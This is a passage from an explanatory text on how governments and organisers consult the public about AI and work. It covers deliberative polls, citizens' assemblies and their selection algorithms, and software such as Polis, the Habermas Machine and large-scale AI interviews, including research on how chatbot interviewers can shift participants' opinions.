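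### A poll on the jobs and abundance futures

A questionnaire on the two futures could begin like this:

> Suppose that both of these societies would work as described. In Society A, AI does much of the work, and everyone who wants a job has one, spending about 20 hours a week on work that other people need done. In Society B, AI does nearly all the work. Nobody needs you to work, and you can spend your time as you like. In both, everyone has the same secure income, twice today's average.
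>
> 1. How much would you like to live in each society yourself, from 0 to 10?
> 2. How good would each be for other people, from 0 to 10?
> 3. Should your country aim for A, B, either or neither, or can't you compare them? Why?
> 4. Would your answer change if everyone in B had twice the income of people in A?

Equal incomes in the first three questions separate the value of being needed from the value of money, and the fourth measures how much money being needed is worth to people. The options have neutral labels because "guaranteed jobs" and "abundance" would each promote one of them. The phrase "nobody needs yours" still favours A, and replacing it with "you never have to work again" would favour B. Half the sample could read each phrase, and each person should see the same one in both questionnaires.

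The briefing offers more openings for bias.

| Part of the briefing | What it would contain | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Daily life | An ordinary week in each society, at equal length | A cheerful family in one and a lonely man in the other |
| Life without a job | Research on unemployed people, retired people and lottery winners | Only the unemployed, which favours A, or only the retired, which favours B |
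| Basic income | What trials found, and how long such payments have lasted | Treating a three-year trial as a forecast of a lifetime |
| Work in Society A | Who would do which jobs, and what they would cost | Leaving out dull jobs, or jobs that machines would do better |
| Power | Who owns the machines, and what citizens could do if the government turned on them | Omitting it, which favours B, or putting it first to frighten people |
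| What nobody knows | Whether either society is achievable, and how people born into it would feel | Presenting one side's guesses as facts |

The organiser could ask a trade union, an AI company, a basic income campaign and a critic of advanced AI to review the briefing document. Each reviewer should be able to demand corrections of factual errors and add a short reply to the other sides' arguments, but not to remove any argument. The expert panel needs the same balance. Four economists who disagreed about taxes might all agree that people can live happily without work, and participants would mistake their agreement for a consensus among experts.

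The timetable could also bias the sample. A full weekend suits retired people better than nurses on shifts or parents of small children, and retired people are most likely to know that life without a job can go well. The organiser can pay for childcare and lost wages, and should report the answers of working and retired people separately.

Even a balanced comparison of A and B leaves out the limited-AI and separate-communities futures. Participants who want nobody to build the systems that either society depends on can answer "neither", but they will have spent two days considering arguments from a briefing that omits the future they prefer. The fairest remedy is to let a separate group, chosen by lottery, decide which futures the poll should cover before anyone writes the briefing.

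## Running a citizens' assembly on a technology

A group chosen by lottery to decide which futures a poll should cover would be acting as a citizens' assembly. Assemblies and deliberative polls are both mini-publics, groups that organisers choose by lottery to resemble a population and ask to deliberate on its behalf. An assembly usually has 20 to 150 members, fewer than most deliberative polls. Its members meet for longer, often over several weekends, and write recommendations together.

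Because members write their own text, they can propose something the organiser never thought of, such as bringing in the abundance future one generation at a time. But an assembly is a poor guide to how many people agree. With 60 members, a vote of 35 to 25 could have gone the other way if the lottery had picked different people.

### From the letter to the reply

Suppose Ruth's government convenes an assembly on AI and work. The government first writes the remit, which is the question members must answer and any limits on what they may propose. The question "How should we help workers adapt to AI?" assumes that AI will change work, whereas members asked "Under what conditions, if any, should AI take over most paid work?" can refuse the change.

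The organiser sends letters to several thousand random addresses. People who are willing to come reply with their age, region and education. A second lottery picks the members from these volunteers, within quotas that make the assembly resemble the country in these respects.

Members spend the first days on evidence. They hear from experts who disagree and from people with direct experience, and they should be able to ask for witnesses the organiser left out. A member might want to hear from a furniture maker whose workshop has closed, for example. Members then split into small groups, each with a facilitator, to discuss which problems matter most and draft proposals. The whole assembly amends these drafts. At a Swiss assembly described in EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), staff edited the text on a large screen in front of the members, so that the final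 wording matched what the members had decided.

The voting rule affects which proposals survive. In a citizens' jury (a small assembly) on AI in Irish health care, 24 jurors rated each recommendation "Love it", "Like it", "Live with it", "Lament it" or "Loathe it". A recommendation passed if at least 80% chose one of the first three ratings (Saintraint, 2025, *IPPOSI Citizens’ Jury on AI in Healthcare*). So a proposal could pass if 20 jurors could only live with it, but one that 19 jurors loved would fail if the other five lamented it. This protects minorities but favours proposals that nobody minds much. The jury also produced a minority report, according to iheed's *Shaping the Future of AI in Healthcare* (2025), which is a good way to record views that the rule would otherwise hide.

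Finally, the convenor should reply to each recommendation separately, by a date it announced in advance, and give reasons for any refusal. Assemblies can have the power to decide, but as *Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?* observes, governments have mostly used them to inform policy. The reply is almost the only way members of an advisory assembly can tell whether anyone took their work seriously.

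### Who gets a seat

Few people accept the invitation, and those who do are not typical. Graduates, for example, are more likely than others to volunteer (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021, *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*). Suppose 100 people volunteer for 20 seats and 80 of them are graduates, compared with 40% of the population. A simple draw would give everyone a 20% chance but would seat about 16 graduates. If quotas reserve eight seats for graduates and 12 for others, the assembly matches the population, but each graduate's chance falls to 10% and everyone else's rises to 60%.

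No method can avoid this conflict between matching the population and treating volunteers equally. But Flanigan and colleagues found that an older method, which picked members one at a time, made volunteers' chances of selection far more unequal than the quotas required. They compared it with their own method on data from ten real panels. In the panel with the most volunteers, 1,727 people volunteered for 110 seats, so the average chance was 6.4%. The older method gave at least one volunteer a chance of no more than 0.03%. The new method raised the lowest chance to 2.6%.

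The new method draws a whole panel at once. A computer lists panels that meet the quotas and gives each a probability of being drawn. It sets these probabilities to make the lowest chance of selection among the volunteers as high as possible, then the second-lowest, and so on. It adds panels to the list until no other panel would make the result fairer, then draws one by lottery.

The probability assigned to each possible panel determines each volunteer's chance of selection. Suppose two young women, two older men, one older woman and one young man volunteer for two seats, and the quotas require one woman and one man, and one young person and one older person. Four of the five qualifying panels pair a young woman with an older man, and the fifth pairs the older woman with the young man. If all five were equally likely, the older woman and the young man would each have a 20% chance of selection,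 and everyone else would have a 40% chance. Giving the older woman and young man's panel a one-in-three chance, and each of the others one in six, gives all six volunteers a one-in-three chance.

The computer could produce the same equal chances with only three possible panels, each with a one-in-three chance of being drawn, but a particular young woman could then serve only with a particular older man. In *Maximally Random Sortition*, de Azevedo and Gölz (2026) criticise the 2021 method, which Gölz helped to design, for relying on a small number of panels. They suggest making every panel that meets the quotas equally likely. This is easier to explain and leaves organisers less room for manipulation, but it generally makes individual chances less equal. They also offer a version that spreads the draw over many panels while keeping individual chances close to equal.

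Quotas on single traits don't guarantee seats for people with a particular combination of traits. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) gives the example of young women, who may be missing from a panel with the right number of women and the right number of young people. In the example above, the panel with the older woman and the young man meets every quota but has no young woman.

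Quotas also cannot correct for a trait that nobody measured. The organisers of a Belgian panel on AI in 2024 sent 16,200 letters and received 1,170 positive replies, a rate of 7.2% (Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union, *A Citizens’ View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU*, 2024). They sent half the letters to less well-off people, arranged childcare, and paid each member €320 for six days. Only three of the 60 members dropped out. But the payment came to about €53 a day, less than a self-employed carpenter like Ruth might earn. In Switzerland, 7,000 letters produced only 177 people willing to attend all four days, or 2.5%. People who placed themselves on the right made up 11% of those who answered the Swiss questionnaire but 7% of those willing to come.

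When so few people accept an invitation, those who do may feel differently about the subject from those who decline. Climate Assembly UK dealt with this in 2020 by setting quotas for how concerned its members were about climate change. An assembly on the AI transition could set quotas for people's attitudes to AI, as well as for people who never use it and people who have no job.

### Consensus conferences and national debates

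Governments and their advisers have experimented with consulting the public about new technologies for nearly four decades. The Danish Board of Technology, which advised Denmark's parliament, held its first consensus conference in 1987, on genetic engineering. Usually, about 15 lay people prepared over two weekends, chose their questions, put them to experts in public, and then wrote a report. After the 1987 conference, parliament excluded genetically modified animals from a national research programme. The panels were too small to represent Denmark, but they had far more control over the agenda than participants in a deliberative poll.

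Britain tried to involve as many people as possible in 2003 with *GM Nation?*, a debate about genetically modified crops. Anyone could attend one of hundreds of local meetings, and people returned about 37,000 feedback forms, most of them hostile to the crops. Because the open meetings might have attracted only campaigners, the organisers also recruited 77 people who had not volunteered, to see whether the forms reflected wider opinion. These people were less hostile at first but became more doubtful as they learned more. The following year, the government approved one variety of modified maize, with conditions, but the company behind it then withdrew it.

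In 2009, the Danish Board of Technology coordinated World Wide Views on Global Warming, in which about 4,000 people in 38 countries discussed the same questions on the same day. The shared briefing and questions made the countries' answers comparable but left participants little time to write their own proposals. The organisers presented the results to the governments negotiating in Copenhagen that December, which failed to agree on a binding treaty.

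### Assemblies on AI

Several assemblies have now considered AI. The Belgian government convened a panel while Belgium held the presidency of the Council of the European Union. A research centre at the Swiss federal university EPFL organised a Swiss assembly with the University of Geneva. IPPOSI, a platform for Irish patient groups, scientists and industry, ran a jury on AI in health care. *How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?* (Carter, Aquino and colleagues, 2024) describes a jury that researchers held on the same subject in Australia.

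| Assembly | Members and time | Question | Main recommendations | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium, 2024 | 60, over three weekends | How AI should develop in Europe, its risks and opportunities, and what to focus on for five years | Help workers without replacing them; keep people involved in decisions; seek global agreements | Feedback from government, EU institutions and companies at a ceremony |
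| Switzerland, 2025 | 40, over four days | Open: members chose the issues | A federal AI office; a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses; a label for human work | None in the organisers' final report |
| Ireland, 2024 | 24, over 12 weeks, mostly online | Whether to increase the use of AI in health care | A statutory regulator; a national strategy by 2026; human oversight | Pending in February 2025; a national strategy in March 2026 |
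| Australia, 2023 | 30, over 18 days | Under which circumstances, if any, health care should use AI | A national charter; an independent decision-making body | Organisers shared the results with government agencies |

The three European groups all wanted AI to help people without taking their place. The Irish jurors said that AI in health care "should always work alongside humans, never replacing them", according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector*. The Belgian members wanted the time AI saves to go into better work and more free time rather than staff cuts, and they worried that fewer workers would mean less money for social security. The Swiss members were more resigned to people losing their jobs and asked for "dignity, and human and financial support" for those who did. All three positions are closer to the jobs future than to the abundance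 future, but none of the groups examined a society in which everyone had a high, secure income without working, so they may have been defending wages and pensions as much as the wish to be needed.

Members had firmer views about who should make decisions. Participants in the Stanford forums on AI agents were more open to risky uses if the user approved the final action. The Belgian members thought final approval was not enough, and wanted people to be able to explain or intervene throughout the process, particularly over a medical diagnosis or a loan. Some thought AI could make diagnoses more objective, but the panel still preferred a human to make the final decision, because a person can be held accountable. This reason matters for the AI transition because, unlike an objection based on AI's mistakes, it would still apply if AI stopped making them.

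The Belgian members also feared that human contact would disappear, and the Swiss members urged people to keep human friends and asked for more public money for sports clubs, scouts and theatre. In NYCI's *Irish Young People Decode AI* (2026), youth juries proposed a free public chatbot that would help students learn but would not act as a therapist. The Swiss proposal would replace some of what Jahoda thought people got from a job, but not the experience of being needed by strangers.

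The Swiss members also wanted everyone to be free to choose whether to use AI. That would be easy to grant for a chatbot but much harder for a whole economy. Ruth could refuse to use AI in her workshop and still lose her customers to a factory that used it.

### Whether anyone acts on the result

Published figures may overstate how many recommendations governments adopt. In 2020, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) reported that public authorities had carried out more than half of the recommendations in about three-quarters of the processes it had information on. It had this information for only 55 of nearly 300 processes, and governments that ignored their assemblies have little reason to keep records.

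A high adoption rate may also mean that members asked for little. Joan Font and colleagues (2018) followed 571 proposals from assemblies and other participatory processes in Spain. Authorities were more likely to carry out proposals that were cheap, fitted existing policy and already had support in the local administration.

The share of an assembly's proposals that a government adopts depends heavily on what counts as adoption. Before France's climate convention met in 2019, President Emmanuel Macron promised to submit its proposals "without filter" to parliament, a referendum or the government's own regulators. Its 150 members produced 149 proposals. Macron rejected three, so on one count he accepted 98%. The news site Reporterre counted only those the government had taken up unchanged, which came to about 10%. In early 2021, the members gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for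 its treatment of their proposals.

Ireland's assembly on abortion, which met in 2016 and 2017, was promised less. Parliament had resolved that the government would respond to every recommendation and, if it accepted one that required a referendum, say when it expected to hold it. Of the members who voted, 64% recommended allowing abortion for any reason, at least early in pregnancy. A parliamentary committee examined the report, and in May 2018, 66% of voters chose to repeal the constitutional ban.

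Promising to reply to an assembly seems wise because a government can keep that promise whatever the assembly recommends, whereas Macron promised to pass on proposals he had not seen. But comparing Ireland with France can't prove that promising a reply is better, because the Irish question concerned a single constitutional clause, while the French proposals ranged from home insulation to advertising. Many Irish politicians were also glad to let somebody else take the first step on abortion. Even a government that takes up an assembly's proposals may fail to win public approval for them. In March 2024, Irish voters heavily rejected two amendments on family and care that had grown out of a later assembly and whose wording the government had changed.

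Adoption is also poor evidence of influence. The Irish health-care jury asked for a national AI strategy by 2026, and the government published one in March of that year. In *Strategy meets reality*, Ward (2026), a partner at the consultancy EY, writes that the strategy is grounded in the jury's recommendations. But the Department of Health's announcement, *Minister for Health publishes Ireland’s first national AI for Care Strategy*, does not mention the jury and presents the strategy as fulfilling a commitment in the government's own programme. The announcement promises mandatory human oversight, but not the new regulator the jurors wanted, with powers to license and penalise. HIQA, the existing health-care watchdog, has since published national guidance, which a generous assessor could count as partial adoption.

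An organiser can reduce this problem by recording the government's plans before the assembly meets. Suppose an assembly makes 25 recommendations, 15 of which were already government policy, and the government adopts five of the other ten. The usual count gives 20 out of 25, or 80%, but only five of the ten new requests succeeded, or 50%.

No country has convened an Irish-style national assembly on AI with a promise of this sort, though Ireland's parliamentary committee on AI has asked for one twice. SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report* (2025) lists an assembly among 85 recommendations, and Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the committee repeated the request in June 2026. In October the government announced a forum on AI's effects in the workplace (The Irish Times' *AI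 will not bring about ‘displacement’ in public service, says Taoiseach* (2026)). The assembly was still a proposal in November, when the committee's vice-chair, James Geoghegan, called for it again (The Irish Times' *Fine Gael considers ‘AI dividend tax credit’ for businesses* (2026)).

The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* recommends a permanent assembly on AI and society, and asks the UK government, not the Scottish government, to set it up. The recommendation came from a one-day event for 99 people from government, the health service, finance, universities and the wider public.

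### How organisers can settle the outcome in advance

Petit and Oleart attended every session of the Belgian panel and of an earlier European Commission panel on virtual worlds. Their *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (2026), the most detailed criticism of assemblies on technology, argues that both panels built support for existing policy while appearing to give citizens a say.

Their best evidence concerns the remit. The Commission asked 150 people what should guide the development of "desirable and fair virtual worlds", so anyone who thought public money should go elsewhere had no obvious way to say so. The Belgian questions also assumed that Europe would keep developing AI. The Australian jury's question included the words "if any", which allowed jurors to reject the use of AI in health care. That makes their support for it, under strong conditions, more meaningful.

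Petit and Oleart also found that the choice of experts was lopsided. At the virtual worlds panel, the organisers played a promotional video by the carmaker Renault without a critical view alongside it. The Belgian panel heard from more than 40 experts, but none from trade unions or from civil society groups critical of the EU's AI law. After members had been very critical of AI in the early sessions, the organisers changed the experts for the last session to "re-balance" this. Organisers who change the experts in response to members' emerging views are steering the members. The simplest safeguard is to publish the list of experts before the first session and let only the members add to it.

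Even well-meaning organisers can bias an assembly. The main expert at the Swiss assembly, Marcel Salathé, came from the EPFL centre that was organising it, and the members later recommended lasting public funding for AI research, naming EPFL as an example. They may well have reached that view independently, since the Swiss survey had found that people trusted universities more than anyone else to develop AI responsibly. Members rated the EPFL team's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but they could judge only the arguments they had heard, and on average their views of AI became more favourable during the assembly.

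Recommendations can also be so general that no government could fail to carry them out. The Belgian members wrote that "everyone must take responsibility for adapting", and nobody could show that a minister had broken that. The organisers had discouraged precise instructions because they thought technical details would soon be out of date, and Missions Publiques' *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence* lists the absence of formal recommendations among the project's strengths. Leaving out software details makes sense, but a success criterion has to be a test that an outcome could fail. "In 2040, anyone can have a doctor review a medical decision made by AI" is such a test, and it doesn't depend on how the AI works. "AI must serve people" is too general to be one.

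Petit and Oleart go too far when they conclude that the panels reproduced the interests of large technology companies. The Belgian members called AI monopolies a danger to democracy and suggested taxing robots. Press Club Brussels reports that their worries about deepfakes and the environment went beyond EU policy. Members can evidently resist a narrow remit to some extent, but an organiser should not rely on them to do so.

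### A world assembly

An assembly of Belgians can't represent the workers in Manila who may lose their wages to AI, so some campaigners want a global assembly. The closest precedent is the Global Assembly on the climate crisis, which brought together 100 people online in late 2021. Its organisers used a lottery weighted by population to pick places around the world, and local groups recruited people there. The members wrote a declaration for that year's UN climate summit in Glasgow, but no government had promised to respond to it.

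A hundred members are very few for the whole world. If seats were allocated by population, only about four members would be American, and four people could hardly represent the range of American opinion about AI. The thousand seats discussed earlier would be better but much more expensive. France budgeted about €5.4 million for its climate convention, or €36,000 per member. At that rate, a thousand members would cost €36 million, before adding long-haul flights and interpreters for dozens of languages. €36 million is less than half a cent per person worldwide, so the price is not a good reason to reject a larger assembly. Meeting online is cheaper, but it makes participation harder for people with poor connections, who may also know least about AI.

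Finding someone to reply to a global assembly is harder, because no world government exists and the companies and states with the most influence over AI have not offered. The philosopher Cristina Lafont also objects to letting any small group chosen by lottery decide for everyone else, and her objection would apply to a thousand people chosen from eight billion.

Campaigners are therefore also considering cheaper designs. According to The Living Library's summary, a report by Connected by Data, a British campaign group, sets out five options, including an independent global assembly, citizens' reviews of AI summits, and a series of dialogues in different countries. Citizens' Track on AI, a coalition with Connected by Data as its interim secretariat, was holding workshops in September 2026 to design a toolkit for community assemblies. Communities could use it to discuss AI in their own languages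 and at times that suit people who work. But if each community also chose its own question, nobody could tell whether carpenters in Kenya and carpenters in Belgium disagreed about being needed or had discussed different things. Asking every assembly a few of the same questions, as World Wide Views did, would make the answers comparable and still leave each assembly time to write its own proposals.

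## Consulting large numbers of people with software

Even a thousand-member assembly would leave out nearly everyone it represented. Software lets many more people take part, and it can sort what they write without anyone reading all of it. Early tools only counted and grouped votes. Newer ones use language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to interview people, draft statements and summarise opinions, so organisers have to check what the software did to the answers as well as what people said.

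### Ranking statements by agreement across groups

Polis, an open-source program from 2012, is the best-known of the early tools. The organiser poses a question and supplies a few opening statements. Participants vote agree, disagree or pass on one statement at a time and can add their own for others to vote on. They can't reply to each other, which leaves little room for abuse.

Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) explain in *Polis* how the software finds groups. It records votes in a table, with +1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass, and fills in each missing vote with the average vote on that statement. It then turns the table into a two-dimensional map on which people who vote alike are close together, and divides the map into two to five groups. It drops anyone who voted on fewer than seven statements.

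Polis ranks statements by their support across groups, so that the largest group doesn't determine the ranking alone. For each group, it estimates the chance that a member agrees with a statement as (agrees + 1)/(votes + 2), then multiplies the groups' estimates together. The added 1 and 2 set the estimate to one-half when a group hasn't voted on a statement.

| Statement | Agree in A | Agree in B | Total | Score |
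|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: Nobody should have to work for a living | 60 of 80 | 10 of 40 | 70 | 61/82 × 11/42 = 0.19 |
| Y: Nobody should become poor because a machine took their job | 45 of 80 | 24 of 40 | 69 | 46/82 × 25/42 = 0.33 |

X has one more supporter, but Y ranks well above it. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* says the measure is meant to counter the "tyranny of the majority". But a small, united group can keep a statement's score low however many other people support it, because group size doesn't affect the score.

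The score also depends on how the software divides participants into groups. A statement with 60% support in each of two groups scores about 0.36, while one with 80% support in each of five groups scores about 0.33, so an organiser can't compare scores from conversations with different numbers of groups.

*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) uses a different rule, which ranks statements by their lowest support in any group. The two rules can give different rankings. A statement with 90% support in one group and 50% in the other beats one with 60% in both when the figures are multiplied (0.45 to 0.36), but loses when only the lowest figure counts. The choice depends on whether strong support in one group can make up for weak support in another, so the organiser should announce the rule before anyone votes.

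*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) found no sign in Polis data that vaguer statements won more support across groups. This eases the concern that either rule would reward vague statements such as "AI should serve people", which almost anyone can agree with. Where people could grade their agreement, vaguer statements drew fewer "strongly agree" answers and more lukewarm ones. A success criterion may therefore not need to be vague to win broad support.

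### Public rules for a chatbot

In 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project and Anthropic used Polis to write a "constitution" for a language model, which is a list of principles the model is trained to follow. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that a sample of 1,002 American adults contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. The researchers removed duplicate, offensive and irrelevant statements, which left 275. Polis found two opinion groups.

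The researchers then took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. This made the cut-off score 0.723, which a statement could reach with about 85% support in each group. They trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. The public's model showed less bias on nine social dimensions, such as age and religion, and did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the matter positively instead of refusing to answer.

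The experiment is good evidence that public input need not make a model worse, but weaker evidence that the model did what the public wanted, which Huang and colleagues did not measure directly. They also excluded people who had never heard of generative AI, and removed statements they could not train a model to follow, such as one saying that AI should report illegal activity. Those choices make sense for designing a chatbot. In a consultation on the four futures, however, the first would exclude many of the people who avoid AI, and the second would exclude the limited-AI future, because the sponsor can't build it into a product.

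Anthropic used little of the public's constitution in its products. It adopted one principle, on disability rights, for Claude 3 in 2024. Its own staff wrote most of the much longer constitution it published in January 2026.

In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to try out democratic ways of setting rules for AI, and it later set up its own "collective alignment" team. In August 2025 it reported that more than 1,000 people around the world had ranked possible answers from a chatbot. Their rankings mostly agreed with OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, and OpenAI changed the document in some places where they disagreed. The participants could influence how ChatGPT answers questions, but OpenAI did not ask them whether it should build more capable systems.

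### Software that drafts statements

Polis can only rank statements that people have written, but the Habermas Machine writes new ones for a group to consider. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described the system in *Science* in 2024. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that fair discussion can make decisions legitimate.

Each person in a group of about five wrote an opinion on a political question. A language model drafted several statements that the group might accept, a second model predicted how each member would rank them, and a simulated vote based on these predictions picked a winner. Members then wrote criticisms, the system revised the statement, and the members chose between the versions.

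More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and a measure of agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points. The revised statements incorporated criticisms from both the minority and the majority. But the human mediators were other participants with little practice, not professionals. The machine also did not check facts, so five people who shared a mistaken belief about basic income could end up with a well-written statement of that belief.

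Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman tried to find out what people value, rather than which statements they would endorse. In a 2024 experiment, a chatbot interviewed 500 Americans about how an AI should respond to three divisive messages, including a request for advice about an abortion. The chatbot asked what they would consider in making a good choice, and wrote each answer up as a short description of a value. Other participants then read about someone who moved from one value to another, and judged whether that person had become wiser. These judgments form the links in a "moral graph", in which the values that people most often see as a gain in wisdom rank highest.

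About 89% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought the graph was fair even if it did not rank their own value highest. Satisfaction straight after an interview is weak evidence. A more interesting result is that values from women who had sought advice about abortion often rose to the top, though nobody had labelled them as experts. In a consultation about work, people who had lived without a job might similarly have more influence than their numbers would give them.

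Generative social choice, which Sara Fish, Paul Gölz and colleagues proposed in 2023, gives up on finding one statement for everybody. It produces a short list in which each statement represents an equal share of the people. With 100 people and five statements, the process works like this:

1. A language model drafts a statement that it expects some group of 20 people to like.
2. The model estimates how highly each person would rate it, using what that person has written.
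3. The system assigns the statement to the 20 people with the highest estimated ratings and sets them aside.
4. It repeats the process with the remaining 80, then 60, and so on.

If the drafts and estimates are good enough, no group of 20 people will all be dissatisfied with the statements they got when some other statement would have satisfied them all. The researchers tested a list of five statements about personalised chatbots on a new sample of 100 Americans, and 93 felt mostly or perfectly represented. That is impressive, though people disagree less fiercely about chatbots than about whether society should need human work.

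OpenAI's grants supported this work, the moral graph, and the collective dialogues that ranked statements by their lowest support. Researchers have since tested other ways of choosing statements. In one method from *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026), a model reads seven facts about each of 20 voters, such as their age, religion and occupation, and then picks a consensus statement.

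### Interviews with 80,508 people

Anthropic (2025) describes a version of Claude that drafts an interview plan for researchers to edit, interviews each person for 10 to 15 minutes, and helps analyse the transcripts. After trying it on 1,250 professionals, the company invited everyone with a Claude account to be interviewed during one week in December 2025. According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages.

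The interviewer asked what people would have AI do for them if they could wave a magic wand, and whether AI had taken a step towards that. It then asked whether AI could develop in ways that went against their values. Claude also sorted the answers, recording one main hope for each person but every concern they raised.

| Main hope | Share | Concern | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing better work | 18.8% | Unreliable AI | 26.7% |
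| Personal growth or wellbeing | 13.7% | Jobs and the economy | 22.3% |
| Help with managing life | 13.5% | Loss of autonomy and agency | 21.9% |
| More free time | 11.1% | Decline in people's own thinking | 16.3% |
| Financial independence | 9.7% | Weak laws and oversight | 14.7% |
| Solving society's problems | 9.4% | Loss of meaning and creativity | 11.7% |

The table leaves out the less common answers, except for "meaning and creativity", which tied for ninth among the concerns. Autonomy came up nearly twice as often. These are the closest categories to the fears that nothing would need doing and that people would not run their own lives, but they aren't exact matches. "Meaning and creativity" also covers artists who think AI devalues their work, for example. Describing the fear of being unneeded, an unemployed American recalled how cars replaced horses: "Now people are afraid that they're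 the horses."

Follow-up questions can reveal things a questionnaire would miss. Many people first said they wanted to be more productive, and when the interviewer asked what that would make possible, they talked about having time for their families. But asking people for the hope behind their answer may also encourage them to think of a nobler hope.

The margin of error on the 21.9% is only about 0.3 percentage points, but it applies only to the kind of user who was interviewed. Nearly half the interviewees lived in North America or Western Europe. Sub-Saharan Africa, with about 15% of the world's people, supplied roughly 2.5% of them. Anthropic warns that these were active users who had found Claude useful enough to keep using it, and 67% of them were positive about AI overall.

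In the company's survey of the American public, people who used AI at work every day were less likely to fear job loss. The survey's overall figure for that fear, 64%, can't be compared with the 22.3% from the interviews, because survey respondents ticked fears on a list and interviewees had to think of their own.

### California asks about work

California ran a public consultation on AI and work through its Engaged California programme. The California Governor's Office announced in *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (2026) that any resident could sign up, and that a smaller group resembling the state's workforce would then discuss the ideas live. According to Government Technology, the state asked how AI had affected people's jobs, how they expected it to affect the economy, and what the government should do.

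Engaged California's *Impact of AI on work* (2026) records that the questionnaire was open from 7 May to 2 July. Engaged California counts 2,706 participants, or about one Californian in 14,500. They volunteered, so we can infer little from the total about how common their views are. Choosing a discussion group that resembles the workforce helps, but it can't bring in people who never heard of the programme or didn't trust it.

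The state published its report in October. The ideas with the most support were holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how people can use AI safely (Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026)). Although the subject was work, none of these ideas is mainly about keeping or replacing jobs. Participants may have cared more about corporate power than officials expected. They may also have agreed most readily on proposals that required no sacrifice from them, and been divided over what should happen to work.

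### When a model speaks for people

Several of these systems use a model to predict what somebody would think, so they depend on how accurately models can predict public opinion. In 2023, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues compared language models' answers to American opinion polls with those of 60 groups of Americans. The typical gap was about as large as the one between Democrats and Republicans on climate change, and the models represented people over 65 particularly badly. In 2024, James Bisbee and colleagues found that ChatGPT's simulated survey responses varied less than real people's.

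Those models are now old, and newer ones may be better. But even a model with better general knowledge couldn't predict from age, religion and income that Ruth objects to being unneeded, while the carpenter next door, who matches her on all three, only wants a guarantee that the payments will continue. An organiser can test the predictions by withholding some people's real ratings from the model and comparing them with its estimates. If the estimates are less accurate for older people or manual workers, the organiser should ask those people directly.

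Sorting written answers also requires judgment. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, studied 1,500 people's descriptions of how a model should behave. They measured how well two readers agreed when labeling the same answers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two people scored 0.49, and a person and a model scored 0.51, so the model agreed with a person about as well as another person did. The answers were hard to label largely because people meant different things by the same request. Nearly half the respondents wanted truthfulness, but some meant claims with sources, others meant expert opinion, and a few meant unpopular views. People who say they want to be needed may differ just as much in what they mean.

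Even a fairly accurate model can misidentify which people hold a rare concern. Suppose that 10% of people fear a loss of meaning, and a model correctly labels 80% of them but also wrongly labels 4% of everyone else. Its estimate will be 11.6%, which is close to the true figure, but nearly a third of the people it counted don't have this fear, and it missed a fifth of those who do. Quotations and regional breakdowns based on these labels could therefore be misleading.

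The California Office of Data and Innovation's *How we used AI to lift the voices of California state employees* describes the state's earlier consultation of its own employees. Staff first tried to have a model extract each proposal from 2,477 comments so that they could rank the proposals by popularity, but gave up because the comments were too complicated. Researchers instead read a random sample and drew up 65 detailed labels, which a model applied to the rest. When the model could not categorize a comment, it sometimes applied all 65 labels. Staff found these errors by comparing the model's labels with their own, and they labelled the last difficult cases by hand.

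Weinberg (2026) warns in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* that a summary can absorb an unusual concern into a broad category or omit it. The examples are hypothetical, but Weinberg has no reason to exaggerate the danger, since their organisation, Carnegie California, helps to run Engaged California. In one example, 200 of 10,000 comments raise a transit plan's effect on an immigrant neighbourhood. Someone who read 100 comments at random would have a 13% chance of seeing none of these. Reading about 150 would cut that chance to 5%, a small job compared with the harm it could prevent. The organiser should also show participants how the software classified their answers and let them correct it.

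### Interviewers who change minds

A chatbot can alter the opinions it collects. In a 2023 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, some of the 1,506 participants wrote about whether social media was good for society with a writing assistant that favoured one side. Both their posts and their answers to a later survey moved towards that side. A chatbot interviewer that helped Ruth put her view into words could have the same effect.

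*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compares the influence of chatbots with that of deliberation. It used 65 proposals from four earlier deliberative polls, including one to give every adult $1,000 a month. Each of the 4,088 American participants rated several proposals, discussed them with one of six leading models, and rated them again. A quarter of participants, the control group, discussed travel instead.

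The conversations about policy lasted ten minutes on average, and 44% of people said they had changed their views. Individual ratings moved by about one point on a scale from 0 to 10, though some of that is the ordinary variation when people answer twice. Average opinion tended to shift in the same direction as in the deliberative polls, but it did not in the control group.

Hewitt and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' influence was broadly desirable. The argument assumes that deliberative polls are a good standard, but a biased briefing could mislead their participants too. About half of the proposals concerned chatbots and came from the forum that Meta sponsored. Still, the match is some evidence that the models were not just pushing people at random or towards one party.

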